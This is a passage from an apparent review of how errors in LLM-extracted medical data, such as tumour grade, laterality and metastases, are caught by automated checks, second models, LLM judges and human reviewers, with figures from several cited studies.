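Incident reports can show how an error happened, and a single well-investigated case could lead other hospitals to look for the same fault. But the reports can't provide a rate, because they don't record how often hospitals used the tool. To estimate a rate, a hospital would have to draw a random sample of treated patients, compare the extracted values with the original medical reports, and ask doctors whether each wrong value had influenced the treatment.

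## Automated checks and how well they catch errors

Software can check every value in a database, which staff rarely have time to do. The simplest checks are rules in ordinary code. A value list rejects any answer that isn't a permitted option. A quote check makes the model copy the words it relied on and confirms that they appear in the report. A consistency rule flags values that contradict each other, such as N0 (no cancer in the lymph nodes) beside two positive nodes. A program can also split a report by side before extraction, so that the model reads about one breast at a time.

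Here is how these rules would deal with the six errors from the invented report on two breast tumours.

| Error in the record | Value list | Quote check | Consistency rule | Split by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left tumour, grade 8 | yes | no | no | no |
| Right tumour, grade 1, when the report gives no grade | no | only if the quote must contain the grade | no | no |
| Left tumour, N category blank | no | no | only if another field holds the positive nodes | no |
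| Right tumour, grade 3, which belongs to the left | no | no | no | yes |
| Left tumour at surgery, grade 2, which belongs to the biopsy | no | no | no | no |
| Liver metastasis, when the report has "possibly" | no | no | only if the M field disagrees | no |

None of the four checks flags the biopsy grade, because grade 2 is a valid value, the words "grade 2" appear in the report, and they describe the correct breast.

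### Value lists

A value list prevents impossible answers but not wrong answers that are on the list. In the mouth cancer study, the list for tumour type included "basaloid", a rare variant. Mallick and Roy found that Nimble gave this answer for 179 reports, although the reference records contained no basaloid tumours.

The number of options per question, which ranged from 3 to 10, had no clear relationship with accuracy. Errors were more common when the right answer was that the surgeon had not removed a structure or that the pathologist had not mentioned it. Mallick and Roy suggest asking first whether the specimen contained any bone, and only then whether the cancer had invaded it, but they have not tested this.

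Some facts also have too many possible values to list. Hein, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models*, tried to list every result a pathologist might report for the antibody stains used on kidney tumours, but found it impractical. Instead, they split each result into four parts (status, intensity, extent and pattern) and gave each part its own short list.

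### A real quote for the wrong tumour

When Ge and Qiu extracted grade and other fields, a program checked whether every supporting quote matched the text of the pathology report exactly. In each batch, 1 to 2% of records had a quote that did not match, and the team repaired or dropped them. This percentage does not measure how often the extracted values were wrong, because a single changed character can make a quote fail even when the value is right, and a wrong value can come with an exact quote.

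Suppose a model reads the invented report and returns this:

> Right tumour, grade: 3
>
> Quote: "Nottingham score 8/9, grade 3"

The quote appears word for word in the report and contains the grade. But the pathologist wrote it under specimen A, the left breast, and the model assigned that grade to the tumour in the right breast. The record still passes the check, and a busy reader who sees the quote may trust the value more than if there were no quote.

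A short quote can also leave out words that express doubt. "A metastasis" appears word for word in "possibly a metastasis", so it would pass as evidence for a liver metastasis.

A stricter program could locate the quote in the report and check the nearest heading above it. Here that heading is "Left breast", which contradicts the model's answer. This method fails when the quoted words appear twice, as "invasive ductal carcinoma" does under specimens A and C. Quote checks also can't find omissions, because a blank field comes with no quote to check.

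### Consistency rules

Mallick and Roy wrote nine consistency rules for the record of a single mouth cancer operation and applied them to each model's answers. One rule flags a stage of N0 recorded with positive lymph nodes, and another flags cancer recorded as having broken out of a lymph node when no node is positive. The number of reports with an error in the table is calculated from the share of reports that each model got fully right.

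| Model | Reports with at least one wrong field | Reports that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | about 297 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | about 1,050 | 66 |
| Tev1 4B | about 1,002 | 91 |
| Nimble 9B | about 1,093 | 112 |

Even if every flagged report contained a model error, the rules caught only 6 to 10% of the reports with errors. Some flags were probably not model errors, since the human-made reference records broke a rule in 23 reports and GLM's answers did so in 22.

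The rules caught some laterality errors. In 42 reports, Tev1's answer for the side of the neck operation conflicted with its answers about the nodes on each side. For example, it gave a result for nodes in the right neck when the surgeon had operated only on the left. Nimble's most common contradiction, in 67 reports, was between the number of positive nodes and the N category.

Most errors went undetected because no rule covered them. None of the nine rules involves the grade or the side of the main tumour. The rules on the T category apply only from T1 upwards, so they could not flag the 343 tumours that Nimble wrongly labelled TX, T0 or Tis. A rule that a measured tumour cannot be T0 would probably have caught most of the 194 false T0 answers.

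An extraction error can also keep a rule from flagging a record. One of the nine rules flags any tumour more than 10 mm deep with a category of T1 or T2. Tev1 recorded many deep tumours as shallower than they were, so the rule had less to flag. It flagged Tev1's answers only once, compared with three times for the reference records. The rule also applied only to the 407 of 1,113 reports that named the eighth edition of the staging manual.

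When a record breaks a rule, the program cannot identify which value is wrong. If the record has N0 and two positive nodes, someone has to read the report to find the error.

Rules that fill gaps instead of flagging conflicts can add errors. The program in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* records M0 (no distant spread) when a pathologist gives T and N but not M. For the left tumour in the invented report, it would record M0 even though the liver lesion on CT was still unexplained.

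### Splitting a report by side

The same program also splits reports at their left and right headings. It would put specimens A and B of the invented report in one piece and specimen C in another. A model that is given only the piece with specimen C cannot copy "grade 3" to the right-sided tumour, though it could still invent a grade.

*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* reports that combining pathology reports and registry records with the hospital's treatment summaries cut the share of cases with no recorded side by nearly 12 percentage points. This makes the data more complete, but it is not evidence that the added sides are correct. The paper gives no error rate for the split.

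Splitting a report by specimen letter is riskier than splitting it by side. Hein and colleagues found that when a second hospital reviewed slides from the first, the specimen that the first hospital called "B" could be "A" in the second hospital's report. A program that relied on the letters could assign a whole specimen's findings to the wrong part of the body.

### Calibration and escalation

When a model gives probabilities with its answers, a hospital can send the doubtful answers to a stronger model or a person, which is called escalation. This works only if the model is well calibrated. Mallick and Roy grouped the answers into ten bands by probability and compared the average probability in each band with the share of answers that were right. The average gap was small, at 0.026 for Tev1 and 0.022 for Nimble. Mallick and Roy cite gaps of 0.06 to 0.13 for models that state their confidence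 in words when answering medical questions.

They then simulated escalation. If Tev1's probability for an answer was below 0.94, they replaced the answer with GLM's. Accuracy rose from 0.917 to 0.982, and 37.7% of the answers went to GLM. With 25 fields in each of 1,113 reports, there were 27,825 answers in total, so the percentages convert to these counts:

| Strategy | Answers sent on | Errors left |
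|---|---|---|
| Tev1 alone | 0 | about 2,310 |
| Tev1, with answers below 0.66 sent to Qwen | about 2,310 | about 2,030 |
| Tev1, with answers below 0.94 sent to GLM | about 10,490 | about 500 |
| GLM alone | 27,825 | about 390 |
| Tev1, with answers below 0.95 sent to a human reviewer | about 11,130 | about 195 |

Sending answers to GLM removed more than three quarters of Tev1's errors, but sending them to Qwen helped little because Qwen was no more accurate than Tev1 overall. The human reviewer row is a best case, since Mallick and Roy assumed that the reviewer is always right. The roughly 195 errors left in that row are therefore all wrong answers to which Tev1 assigned a probability of at least 0.95.

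About four in five of the answers sent on with scores below 0.95 were already correct. A human reviewer would therefore mostly confirm correct answers, which is tedious and makes it easy to stop paying attention.

At any threshold of 0.8 or higher, at least 89% of reports contained at least one doubtful answer, and at 0.94 the average was more than nine per report. A hospital therefore cannot save work by setting aside a few difficult reports. Privacy is also a problem because GLM ran in the cloud, so text from most patients' reports would have to leave the hospital.

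The result may differ slightly in practice, because GLM's replacement answers in the simulation came from a run in which it answered all 25 questions at once, while a real system would send it only the doubtful ones. Nimble had trouble with long question lists, which is a reason to test the exact set-up a hospital plans to use.

### Why confident errors escape

Escalation is least useful when a model makes the same mistake consistently, as Tev1 did when it answered "not involved" for patients whose surgeons had removed no bone. Its average probability on the bone question was 0.845, but it was right only about half the time. This probability measures how much weight the model gives one option relative to the others on the list, so it can be high for a wrong answer if the model consistently applies the wrong meaning to an option.

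Since those answers averaged 0.845, some of them fell below 0.94, and the simulation would have sent them to GLM. A lower threshold would have sent fewer answers to GLM but left more of the errors in the database.

Good calibration overall can hide a failure like this one. The bone question accounts for only one answer in 25, so its gap of 0.34 between probability and accuracy adds less than 0.014 to the overall average. Answers on which the model is underconfident can cancel even that.

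Counting how often each model gave each answer would have exposed the problem without a reference standard. Tev1 never chose "bone not resected" in 1,113 reports, and Nimble recorded no tumour in 194 patients who had an operation for mouth cancer. Anyone familiar with mouth cancer surgery would find both results implausible.

Mallick and Roy recommend measuring accuracy and calibration separately for each field and using a decision model only where both are good. Tev1 meets that standard for grade and the T category but not for bone or depth of invasion.

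### Comparing two models

Asking the same model twice catches almost none of its errors. In Mallick and Roy's main test, about 8% of Tev1's answers were wrong. When they repeated all 25 questions for 100 reports, the model changed only 6 of its 2,500 answers, so it repeated nearly all of its mistakes.

A different model is more likely to make different mistakes. Tev1 and Qwen had the same overall accuracy, but Tev1 was right about the pattern of invasion in 94.9% of reports and Qwen in only 39.9%, while Qwen was much better at depth. When two models disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, so comparing Tev1 with Qwen would have flagged many errors in both fields, though it would not have shown which one was wrong.

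Ge and Qiu audited their extraction by having a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read 320 of the reports, from 32 cancer research projects, and comparing its answers with gpt-6-luna's. When both models gave a value, they agreed in 97 to 100% of reports, depending on the field. Only 8 of 1,100 pairs of values contradicted each other. Agreement on grade had a kappa of 0.95.

In nearly all the disagreements, one model gave a value and the other left the field blank. The first model may have invented the value, or the second may have missed it. Comparing two models' outputs can therefore expose omissions, which quote checks cannot. The comparison fails when both models miss the same fact or attach the same grade to the wrong tumour.

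The audit covered 4% of the reports, so it estimated how reliable the labels were but did not correct any errors in the other 96%. A hospital could run a second model on every report at roughly twice the cost.

A model can also check data that people entered. Mallick and Roy suggest comparing the model's confident answers with an existing database and reviewing the disagreements by hand. In their data, 60% of Tev1's answers (roughly 16,700) met a confidence threshold of 0.95, and 98.9% of those were right. About 180 would have been wrong, so some of the disagreements would be false alarms.

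### Detecting side errors in radiology reports

Comparing an extracted value with the report cannot reveal a mistake the doctor made when writing the report. Weng, Chou and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan (*Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, 2025). A radiologist read the reports and found laterality errors in 120 of them (1.2%). The rate was 1.47% in reports covering several examinations and 0.57% in those covering only one.

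In the team's best method, GPT-4o extracted each body part and its side in standard terms, and hand-coded rules compared the result with the doctor's order for the X-ray. If the order was for the left knee, for instance, the rules flagged a fracture of the right tibia (shinbone). They did not flag a fracture of the right collarbone on a chest X-ray, because a chest X-ray includes both collarbones.

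These results cover 1,804 reports from a branch whose reports the team had not used for development. Eighteen contained a side error. The counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Errors found (of 18) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10 | 2 |
| Rules adapted to individual radiologists' writing | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 |
| GPT-4o extraction, then rules | 16 | 7 |

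GPT-4o alone found as many errors as the combined method, but only 22% of its alarms were real, compared with 70%.

Weng and colleagues also made an artificial test set of 1,778 reports, half of them correct and half with one "left" or "right" reversed. In this set, 98% of the reports GPT-4o flagged contained an error, a far higher share than in the real set. The main reason for the difference is that errors are much rarer in practice. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct reports in the artificial set and about 3% in the real one. But the real set had about 99 correct reports for every one with an error, so even this low rate produced more false alarms than real ones. Testing a checker for extraction errors on a set in which half the records are wrong will similarly overstate the share of its alarms that are real in practice.

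The most common cause of the combined method's mistakes was a radiologist's deliberate comparison with the other side. For example, the code flagged a phrase about the opposite knee as an error.

The recall of 89% is uncertain because the test included only 18 errors. One radiologist labelled all the reports, treated ambiguous cases as correct and did not look at the images. If the order and the report both named the wrong side, the method would miss the error.

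The same kind of comparison could check an extracted side against an operating list or scan request. Like the surgical time-out, it would not help much with the woman in the invented report, because she needs surgery on both breasts.

### Refining the instructions for kidney cancer reports

Developers can also study errors to prevent new ones. Hein and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas ran GPT-4o on 152 varied kidney tumour reports. After each run, they compared its output with a reference set and decided whether each disagreement came from the model, the reference answer or unclear instructions. They also judged whether the disagreement was serious enough to affect later research. Then they corrected the reference set, rewrote the instructions and ran the model again.

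Many disagreements came from questions the team had not settled. A "peripancreatic mass" lies near the pancreas, not in it, so the team had to instruct the model not to record it as a metastasis to the pancreas. The team also specified that a kidney cancer growing directly into a neighbouring organ is not metastatic. When a surgeon had removed a cancerous kidney together with a healthy adrenal gland, the team had to decide whether the "anatomical site" field should list both.

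After six rounds, the model made a major error in 14 of the 1,413 items it extracted (0.99%). That figure is probably optimistic, because the team had adjusted the instructions to suit the same 152 reports. The team had also made the first version of the reference set by correcting the model's output, which makes plausible mistakes easier to overlook.

A larger test used 2,297 kidney tumour reports for which the hospital already had structured data. The F1 score was 0.97 for metastasis and averaged 0.99 across six tumour types. UT Southwestern's news release *UTSW builds AI-driven system to improve data collection* (2025) describes these scores as 97% and 99% accuracy, but F1 combines precision and recall and is not the percentage of answers that were correct.

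One kind of misattribution persisted after the refinement. Some reports described several specimens and gave a test result without identifying the specimen tested. The model was instructed to mark the specimen as unknown, but it often copied the result to every specimen with similar tissue. Adding a worked example to the prompt did not solve the problem. Hein and colleagues counted the error as minor if the specimens contained the same cancer and as major if one of them was benign. Their experience suggests that clearer instructions work better for fixing disagreements about definitions than for stopping a model from filling in information missing from the source.

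### Why a second model misses omissions

An LLM judge is a second language model that checks the first model's output against the source. Hospitals and software companies like LLM judges because they are cheap and need no reference answers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether judges can detect a missing fact, using notes of medical consultations instead of cancer records.

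The researchers first needed notes known to be complete. Two public collections pair consultation transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes the researchers examined differed from their transcripts in at least one important way. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match, and planted one error in a copy.

This produced 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct and one flawed version. The flawed note left out a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. The main test used 495 pairs, 293 of them with omissions.

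Fox and colleagues built eight versions of a judge. All of them checked whether the transcript supported the note, and some also checked whether the note left out anything important. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. Half gave a single opinion, and the rest combined eight.

The first measure was discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap when the team repeated the test with a Gemini model.

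A judge can look up an added fact in the transcript, but to catch a missing fact it has to recognise that something should be there, with no words in the note to check. Similarly, a judge that reads "right tumour, grade 3" can search the pathology report for the grade, but if the record omits a metastasis, nothing in the record indicates the omission.

Discrimination also overstates how useful a judge would be, since a hospital has only one version of each note. The yes-or-no judges that checked for missing facts flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct ones. When false alarms were capped at 10%, the best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

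Small changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. Instructing the team's existing judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of correct notes. An automatic search for better prompts produced no improvement that held up on new consultations.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues used two methods to turn the search for something missing into a series of checks for something present.

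The first method used separate steps. A model listed the important facts from the transcript alone. A second stage removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. The judge then checked whether each fact was in the note, and the program flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. The second method combined the listing and checking in one long prompt and let the model reason at greater length.

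| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 3 of 112 (2.7%) |
| One long prompt | 108 of 293 (36.9%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |

The single prompt found more omissions and cost about 5 cents per note, roughly a tenth as much as the separate steps when there was only one note per consultation. But it returned only a score, while the separate steps named the missing fact, so a doctor would know to check for an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, instead of comparing the whole note with the transcript.

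Both methods still missed most omissions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At the measured rates, the separate steps would flag about 37 of the 150, along with about 23 correct notes. The single prompt would flag about 55 of the 150, along with about 53 correct notes. Both methods caught omissions of critical facts more often, at rates of 39.7% for the separate steps and 58.9% for the single prompt.

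Averaging the results of the fact checks into one score lost much of their benefit. A transcript yielded about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changed the average. In a smaller test, flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6% of omissions, while a threshold on the average score detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

Both methods did poorly when the flawed note left out the main statement of a fact but still gave the fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the separate steps flagged none. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a reader can still find the fact. Others matter, for example when a doctor looks for an examination finding in its usual section and does not read the rest.

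The single prompt's threshold also failed on real notes from commercial AI scribes. The rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which would have flagged 44.2% of the notes with no confirmed error. A hospital would have to set the threshold again using its own notes.

Fox and colleagues chose the final flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which can make a method look better than it is. For the separate steps, however, detection was 27.8% on the pairs not used to choose the rule, slightly higher than the overall figure.

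Extraction into fixed fields may be easier to check than a consultation note, because the fields already define what to check. If the N category is blank, the program can have a judge check whether the pathologist gave one. But if the model missed a right-breast tumour, the database has no row for it, so there is no blank field to check. The judge would first have to list every tumour in the report. Fox and colleagues did not test either task.

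### Judging a whole dataset

A database can be unreliable even when most individual values are right. *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* is a paper from Flatiron Health, an American company that turns cancer records into research data. It gives the example of a date that is wrong by a few days and puts events in the wrong order. If a metastasis were dated shortly before the diagnosis instead of shortly after, each date would be nearly right, but the patient's history would make no sense.

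*Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Flatiron's VALID framework, which combines three kinds of test. The first compares the model's accuracy on each variable with that of expert human abstractors, showing where improvement is most needed. The second runs automated checks for contradictory or implausible values. The third repeats a research analysis with the model-extracted data and compares the result with that of the same analysis on human-extracted data, or with an outside standard.

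The framework also compares accuracy between groups of patients. A model could be 95% accurate overall but much less accurate for patients from one hospital whose older reports were badly scanned. If those patients also tend to be poorer or to belong to one ethnic group, research based on the data could be biased against them.

Repeating an analysis can reveal errors that are all in the same direction. If a model often recorded stage III cancers as stage II, survival for stage II would look worse than in human-extracted data. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and some errors would not affect the result, such as swapping left and right in 5% of breast cancer records when the analysis measures overall survival.

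In *ASSESSING QUALITY OF A LARGE LANGUAGE MODEL (LLM)-DERIVED PROSTATE CANCER (PC) REAL-WORLD*, Ward, Qian and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to a prostate cancer dataset to judge whether it was suitable for research. Passing these tests would not make each record safe to use in treatment. A researcher studying thousands of men can tolerate a few Gleason scores of 3+4 recorded as 4+3, but a urologist advising one of those men needs that man's score to be right.

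## Human review and how well it catches errors

Hospitals often rely on a person to approve what a model extracts. How much that person has to read to catch an error depends on the kind of error. To catch the errors in the invented breast report, a reviewer would have to do the following.

| Error in the record | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| Left tumour, grade 8 | Know that grades stop at 3 |
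| Right tumour, grade 1, when the report gives no grade | Open the cited passage and see that it contains no grade |
| Right tumour, grade 3, which belongs to the left | Find the passage and read back to the specimen heading |
| Left tumour at surgery, grade 2, which belongs to the biopsy | Find the passage and check the date and procedure |
| Liver metastasis, when the report has "possibly" | Read the whole sentence, then look for later scans |
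| Left tumour, N category blank | Read the report from beginning to end |

If a model invents a grade for a right-sided tumour, a reviewer can reject it in seconds when the software stores the passage the model cited. Without that passage, the reviewer has to read the whole report to confirm that it gives no grade for that tumour.

Links from extracted values to their source passages help reviewers find hallucinations faster, but they are almost no help in finding omissions, because a blank field has no passage to link to. A reviewer can read a one-page report in a couple of minutes, but the median patient in the UNC Health study had 202 reports, and a missed metastasis could be in any of them.

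### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that advises doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

The review's clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, which describes how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

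| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be weaker for extracted data, because reading a mammogram takes judgement, while a reviewer can look up "grade 3" in the report. But a good extraction tool makes far fewer errors than the later suggestions, 30% of which were wrong, so its reviewers have less reason to stay alert.

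*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that AI assistance with microscope slides can also lead pathologists to make clinically important diagnostic errors, and that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. These pathologists were judging images, so the result is only indirect evidence about checking text.

People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. If that holds for extraction, reviewers will be least critical of blank fields and of values drawn from long records. The review also reports that explaining the AI's decision to users does not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases trust in a wrong answer. Showing reviewers the pathologist's original sentence would therefore probably help them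 more than showing them the model's explanation of why it chose a particular grade.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes an example of the bias in a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. For 100 general medicine admissions, residents, who are doctors in training, edited summaries of each hospital stay. They changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, so the amount of editing was a misleading measure of quality.

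### A randomised trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial that measured which errors doctors corrected. Researchers at one paediatric emergency department randomised 153 children who were going home. Doctors prepared the discharge documents from either standard templates or a draft by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

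| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by the doctor | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition without support | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Doctors removed 82% of the unsupported additions but corrected only 27% of the wrong expansions. With 22 errors of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for expansions. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

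Yesil suggests that doctors easily spot a claim that the chart does not support but skim past a plausible expansion of medical shorthand. An invented symptom would also clash with the doctor's memory of the child they had just seen. But a wrong expansion appears where the doctor expects something and looks like a tidier version of what they typed.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. That looks like careful review, yet most of the wrong expansions survived it.

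No discrepancy in the 117 final records counted as seriously consequential, but only 58 of those records involved the model, so the true rate of such discrepancies for AI drafts could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The researchers did not measure the children's long-term health. They also left 36 of the 153 children, nearly a quarter, out of the analysis, and the results could differ if those children's visits were unusual.

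Cancer records are full of shorthand with more than one meaning, and some of it concerns the fields in this report.

| Shorthand | Possible meanings | Field at risk |
|---|---|---|
| RT | right; radiotherapy | Laterality |
| PD | poorly differentiated; progressive disease | Grade |
| BM | bone marrow; bone metastasis; brain metastasis | Metastatic site |

If a model expands "BM positive" to "brain metastasis" when the doctor meant bone marrow, the result is still a valid, plausible entry. Anyone who reads only the expanded text can't see that the abbreviation was ambiguous. A tool that shows the original abbreviation beside the expansion would at least give the reviewer a chance to question it.

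The trial can't show how often cancer specialists would miss such errors. Emergency doctors checked drafts about patients they had just treated, while a cancer registrar has usually never met the patient, so can't rely on memory to spot an invented fact. But registrars read cancer shorthand every day, so they may do better on abbreviations than the emergency doctors did.

### Planted errors and missed omissions

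Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Fox and colleagues collected published results from this and similar tests to compare with their LLM judges.

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors, so they missed most errors of both kinds. LLM judges are much worse at finding omissions than at finding added facts, but people don't seem to have this weakness.

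Reviewers did better in two other studies. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside the text found about half of the omissions. Fox and colleagues regard that figure as an optimistic upper bound. Shen and colleagues tested whether twelve radiologists could notice missing words.

| Reviewers | What they looked for | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Omissions and objective errors in draft messages | about 25 to 33% of each |
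| Clinicians with the source (Bedi and colleagues) | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Missing words | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

The radiologists had the easiest task because a missing word can make a sentence nonsensical. A summary that omits the patient's lung metastases still reads well, so the error is harder to notice.

All of these reviewers checked prose. Registrars who check a fixed list of fields may notice more omissions, except when the model has overlooked an entire tumour.

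These rates make the earlier harm calculation look optimistic. It assumed that the doctor preparing a tumour board case misses 30% of the errors that would change treatment. If that doctor missed 70%, which is closer to what Biro and colleagues found, the number of patients harmed would rise from 1.2 to 2.8 in 10,000. The 2% hallucination rate that doctors reported in the Stanford pilot is also probably a minimum, since they may have missed some hallucinations.

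Multiple reviewers may still disagree about whether an error is real. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether the errors flagged by an automated checker were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Review can even remove facts that the model got right. In a South Korean study reported by the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote 300 discharge notes manually and produced another 300 by editing AI drafts. On a scale from 1 to 5 for completeness, the manual notes scored 4.03, the edited drafts 4.23 and the unedited drafts 4.34. The physicians may have cut details that they thought unimportant but the evaluators wanted included. The median time per note was 69.5 seconds for manual writing and 32 seconds for editing, which leaves little time to look for omissions.

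### Errors people make when they extract data

An imperfect review could still produce a record as good as one a person makes alone. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three small open models on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. The assistant and each model filled in 185 fields per report. The reference standard was an expert sonographer's double-checked answers.

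The research assistant was right on 98.4% of the fields and the best model, gpt-oss-20b, on 86.0%. That is about 3 errors per report for the assistant and 26 for the model.

The research assistant and the model also made different kinds of errors. The research assistant rarely misread a clinical finding but sometimes broke the rules for entering it, for example by failing to split a nodule's three dimensions across three fields. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, compared with 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of fixed-option fields. In text and fixed-option fields, it left out findings, mishandled negation or matched a term to the wrong option. The four percentages would average about 78% across all the fields, not 86%, so Li and colleagues probably calculated them on a different basis.

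One proposal is for automatic rules to check the dates and numbers while people check the fields that need interpretation. But only eight of the fields hold dates or numbers, and 176 hold text or a choice from a list, so the reviewer would still have to check nearly everything.

To reduce the model's error rate from 14.0% to the research assistant's 1.6%, a reviewer would have to catch about 89% of its errors without adding any. If reviewers caught only 50.4% of errors, the rate Bedi and colleagues measured for omissions, accuracy would reach only about 93%. GLM, a better model, roughly matched the research assistant without review, getting 98.6% of the fields in the mouth cancer reports right, although those fields may have been easier.

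The research assistant was also unusually accurate. Shankar and colleagues cite error rates of 5 to 20% for experienced staff. *Bridging the data latency gap* describes a study of genomic test results in 675 reports. The cancer registry's entries agreed with a manual review 91% of the time, and an automated pipeline's entries agreed 97%.

*RadOnc-GPT* (2025) reports on a model that labels what happened to patients after radiotherapy. Its labels disagreed with the existing ones in 48 cases. The existing label was wrong in 30 of them, the model was wrong in 13, and the other 5 remained unclear. As with the lung cancer registry, a review of disagreements misses any errors that the model and the existing labels share.

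The choice of human comparison also matters. A study that compares a model plus a reviewer with one person working alone is comparing two readings of each record with one, so some of the improvement may come from the second reading rather than from the AI. Double human reading, in which two people extract the data separately and a third settles their disagreements, is then the fairer comparison. It is also the right comparison where two people already do the work, as they often do when researchers build a reference standard. For a registry that normally has one registrar read each record, a single registrar is the fair comparison.

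Double reading can be very accurate. If two people each got 1.6% of the endometriosis fields wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.03% of fields (0.016²), or one field in every 21 reports. They would disagree on about six fields per report, and the third person would have to resolve them. Real readers share training and habits, so they would make some of the same mistakes, and both would be wrong more often than this estimate.

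### Ways to organise the review

Calls for human review rarely specify what the reviewer should do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) quotes Frank Po-Yen Lin, a deputy editor of *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*: "Specialist oversight is mandatory before any LLM output informs multidisciplinary oncological decision-making." This is one editor's comment on a study of treatment advice, not a policy of the American Society of Clinical Oncology.

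The study shows why the specialist can't rely on the model to notice missing information. The investigators wrote 35 fictional cases of womb cancer and left decisive information out of six. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised that it needed more information in five of the six, while GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in three.

A hospital could have someone check every high-consequence field, such as the M category, the margins and the side, however confident the model is. The reviewer would then see confident errors like Tev1's answers about bone, which a probability threshold can let through. But if 98% of the values are right, the reviewer confirms 49 out of every 50. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has entered their own would avoid automation bias, but it would also eliminate nearly all the time saved on those fields.

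Checking only flagged fields takes less work than checking every field. A field could be flagged because the model gave its value a low probability, because the value breaks a consistency rule, or because two models disagree. But reviewers may assume that an unflagged value is right. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes a tool for endometriosis reports that directs reviewers to the fields needing interpretation and highlights the supporting text. In design workshops, a primary concern was that the highlighting could falsely reassure users and encourage them to skim important fields. The tool processes reports in batches and paces the review to reduce fatigue.

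Flags on single fields also work poorly when the model gets much of a report wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b fell below 65% accuracy on a few reports because of an unusual format or many negative and conditional findings. A reviewer used to occasional errors might not expect a third of the values to be wrong. Li and colleagues suggest fully reviewing reports with an unusual structure.

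Random audits measure how often the tool is wrong, but they correct only the records in the sample. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen values and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be slightly above 1%. The sample has to include blank fields, or the audit will miss every omission. Rare cases need their own sample. If 5% of breast reports describe tumours on both sides, 300 random reports will include only about 15 of them, too few to measure how often the model confuses the sides.

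A hospital could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting a few known errors in the records they check, as Biro and colleagues did with messages. It would then need to remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final signed records. A program can do this for every patient and show what reviewers changed, but the comparison alone can't identify errors they missed. The 16 wrong expansions in the emergency trial were the same in the draft and the final record, as was all the text that the model got right. Someone still has to check a sample of the unchanged text against the source to find such errors.

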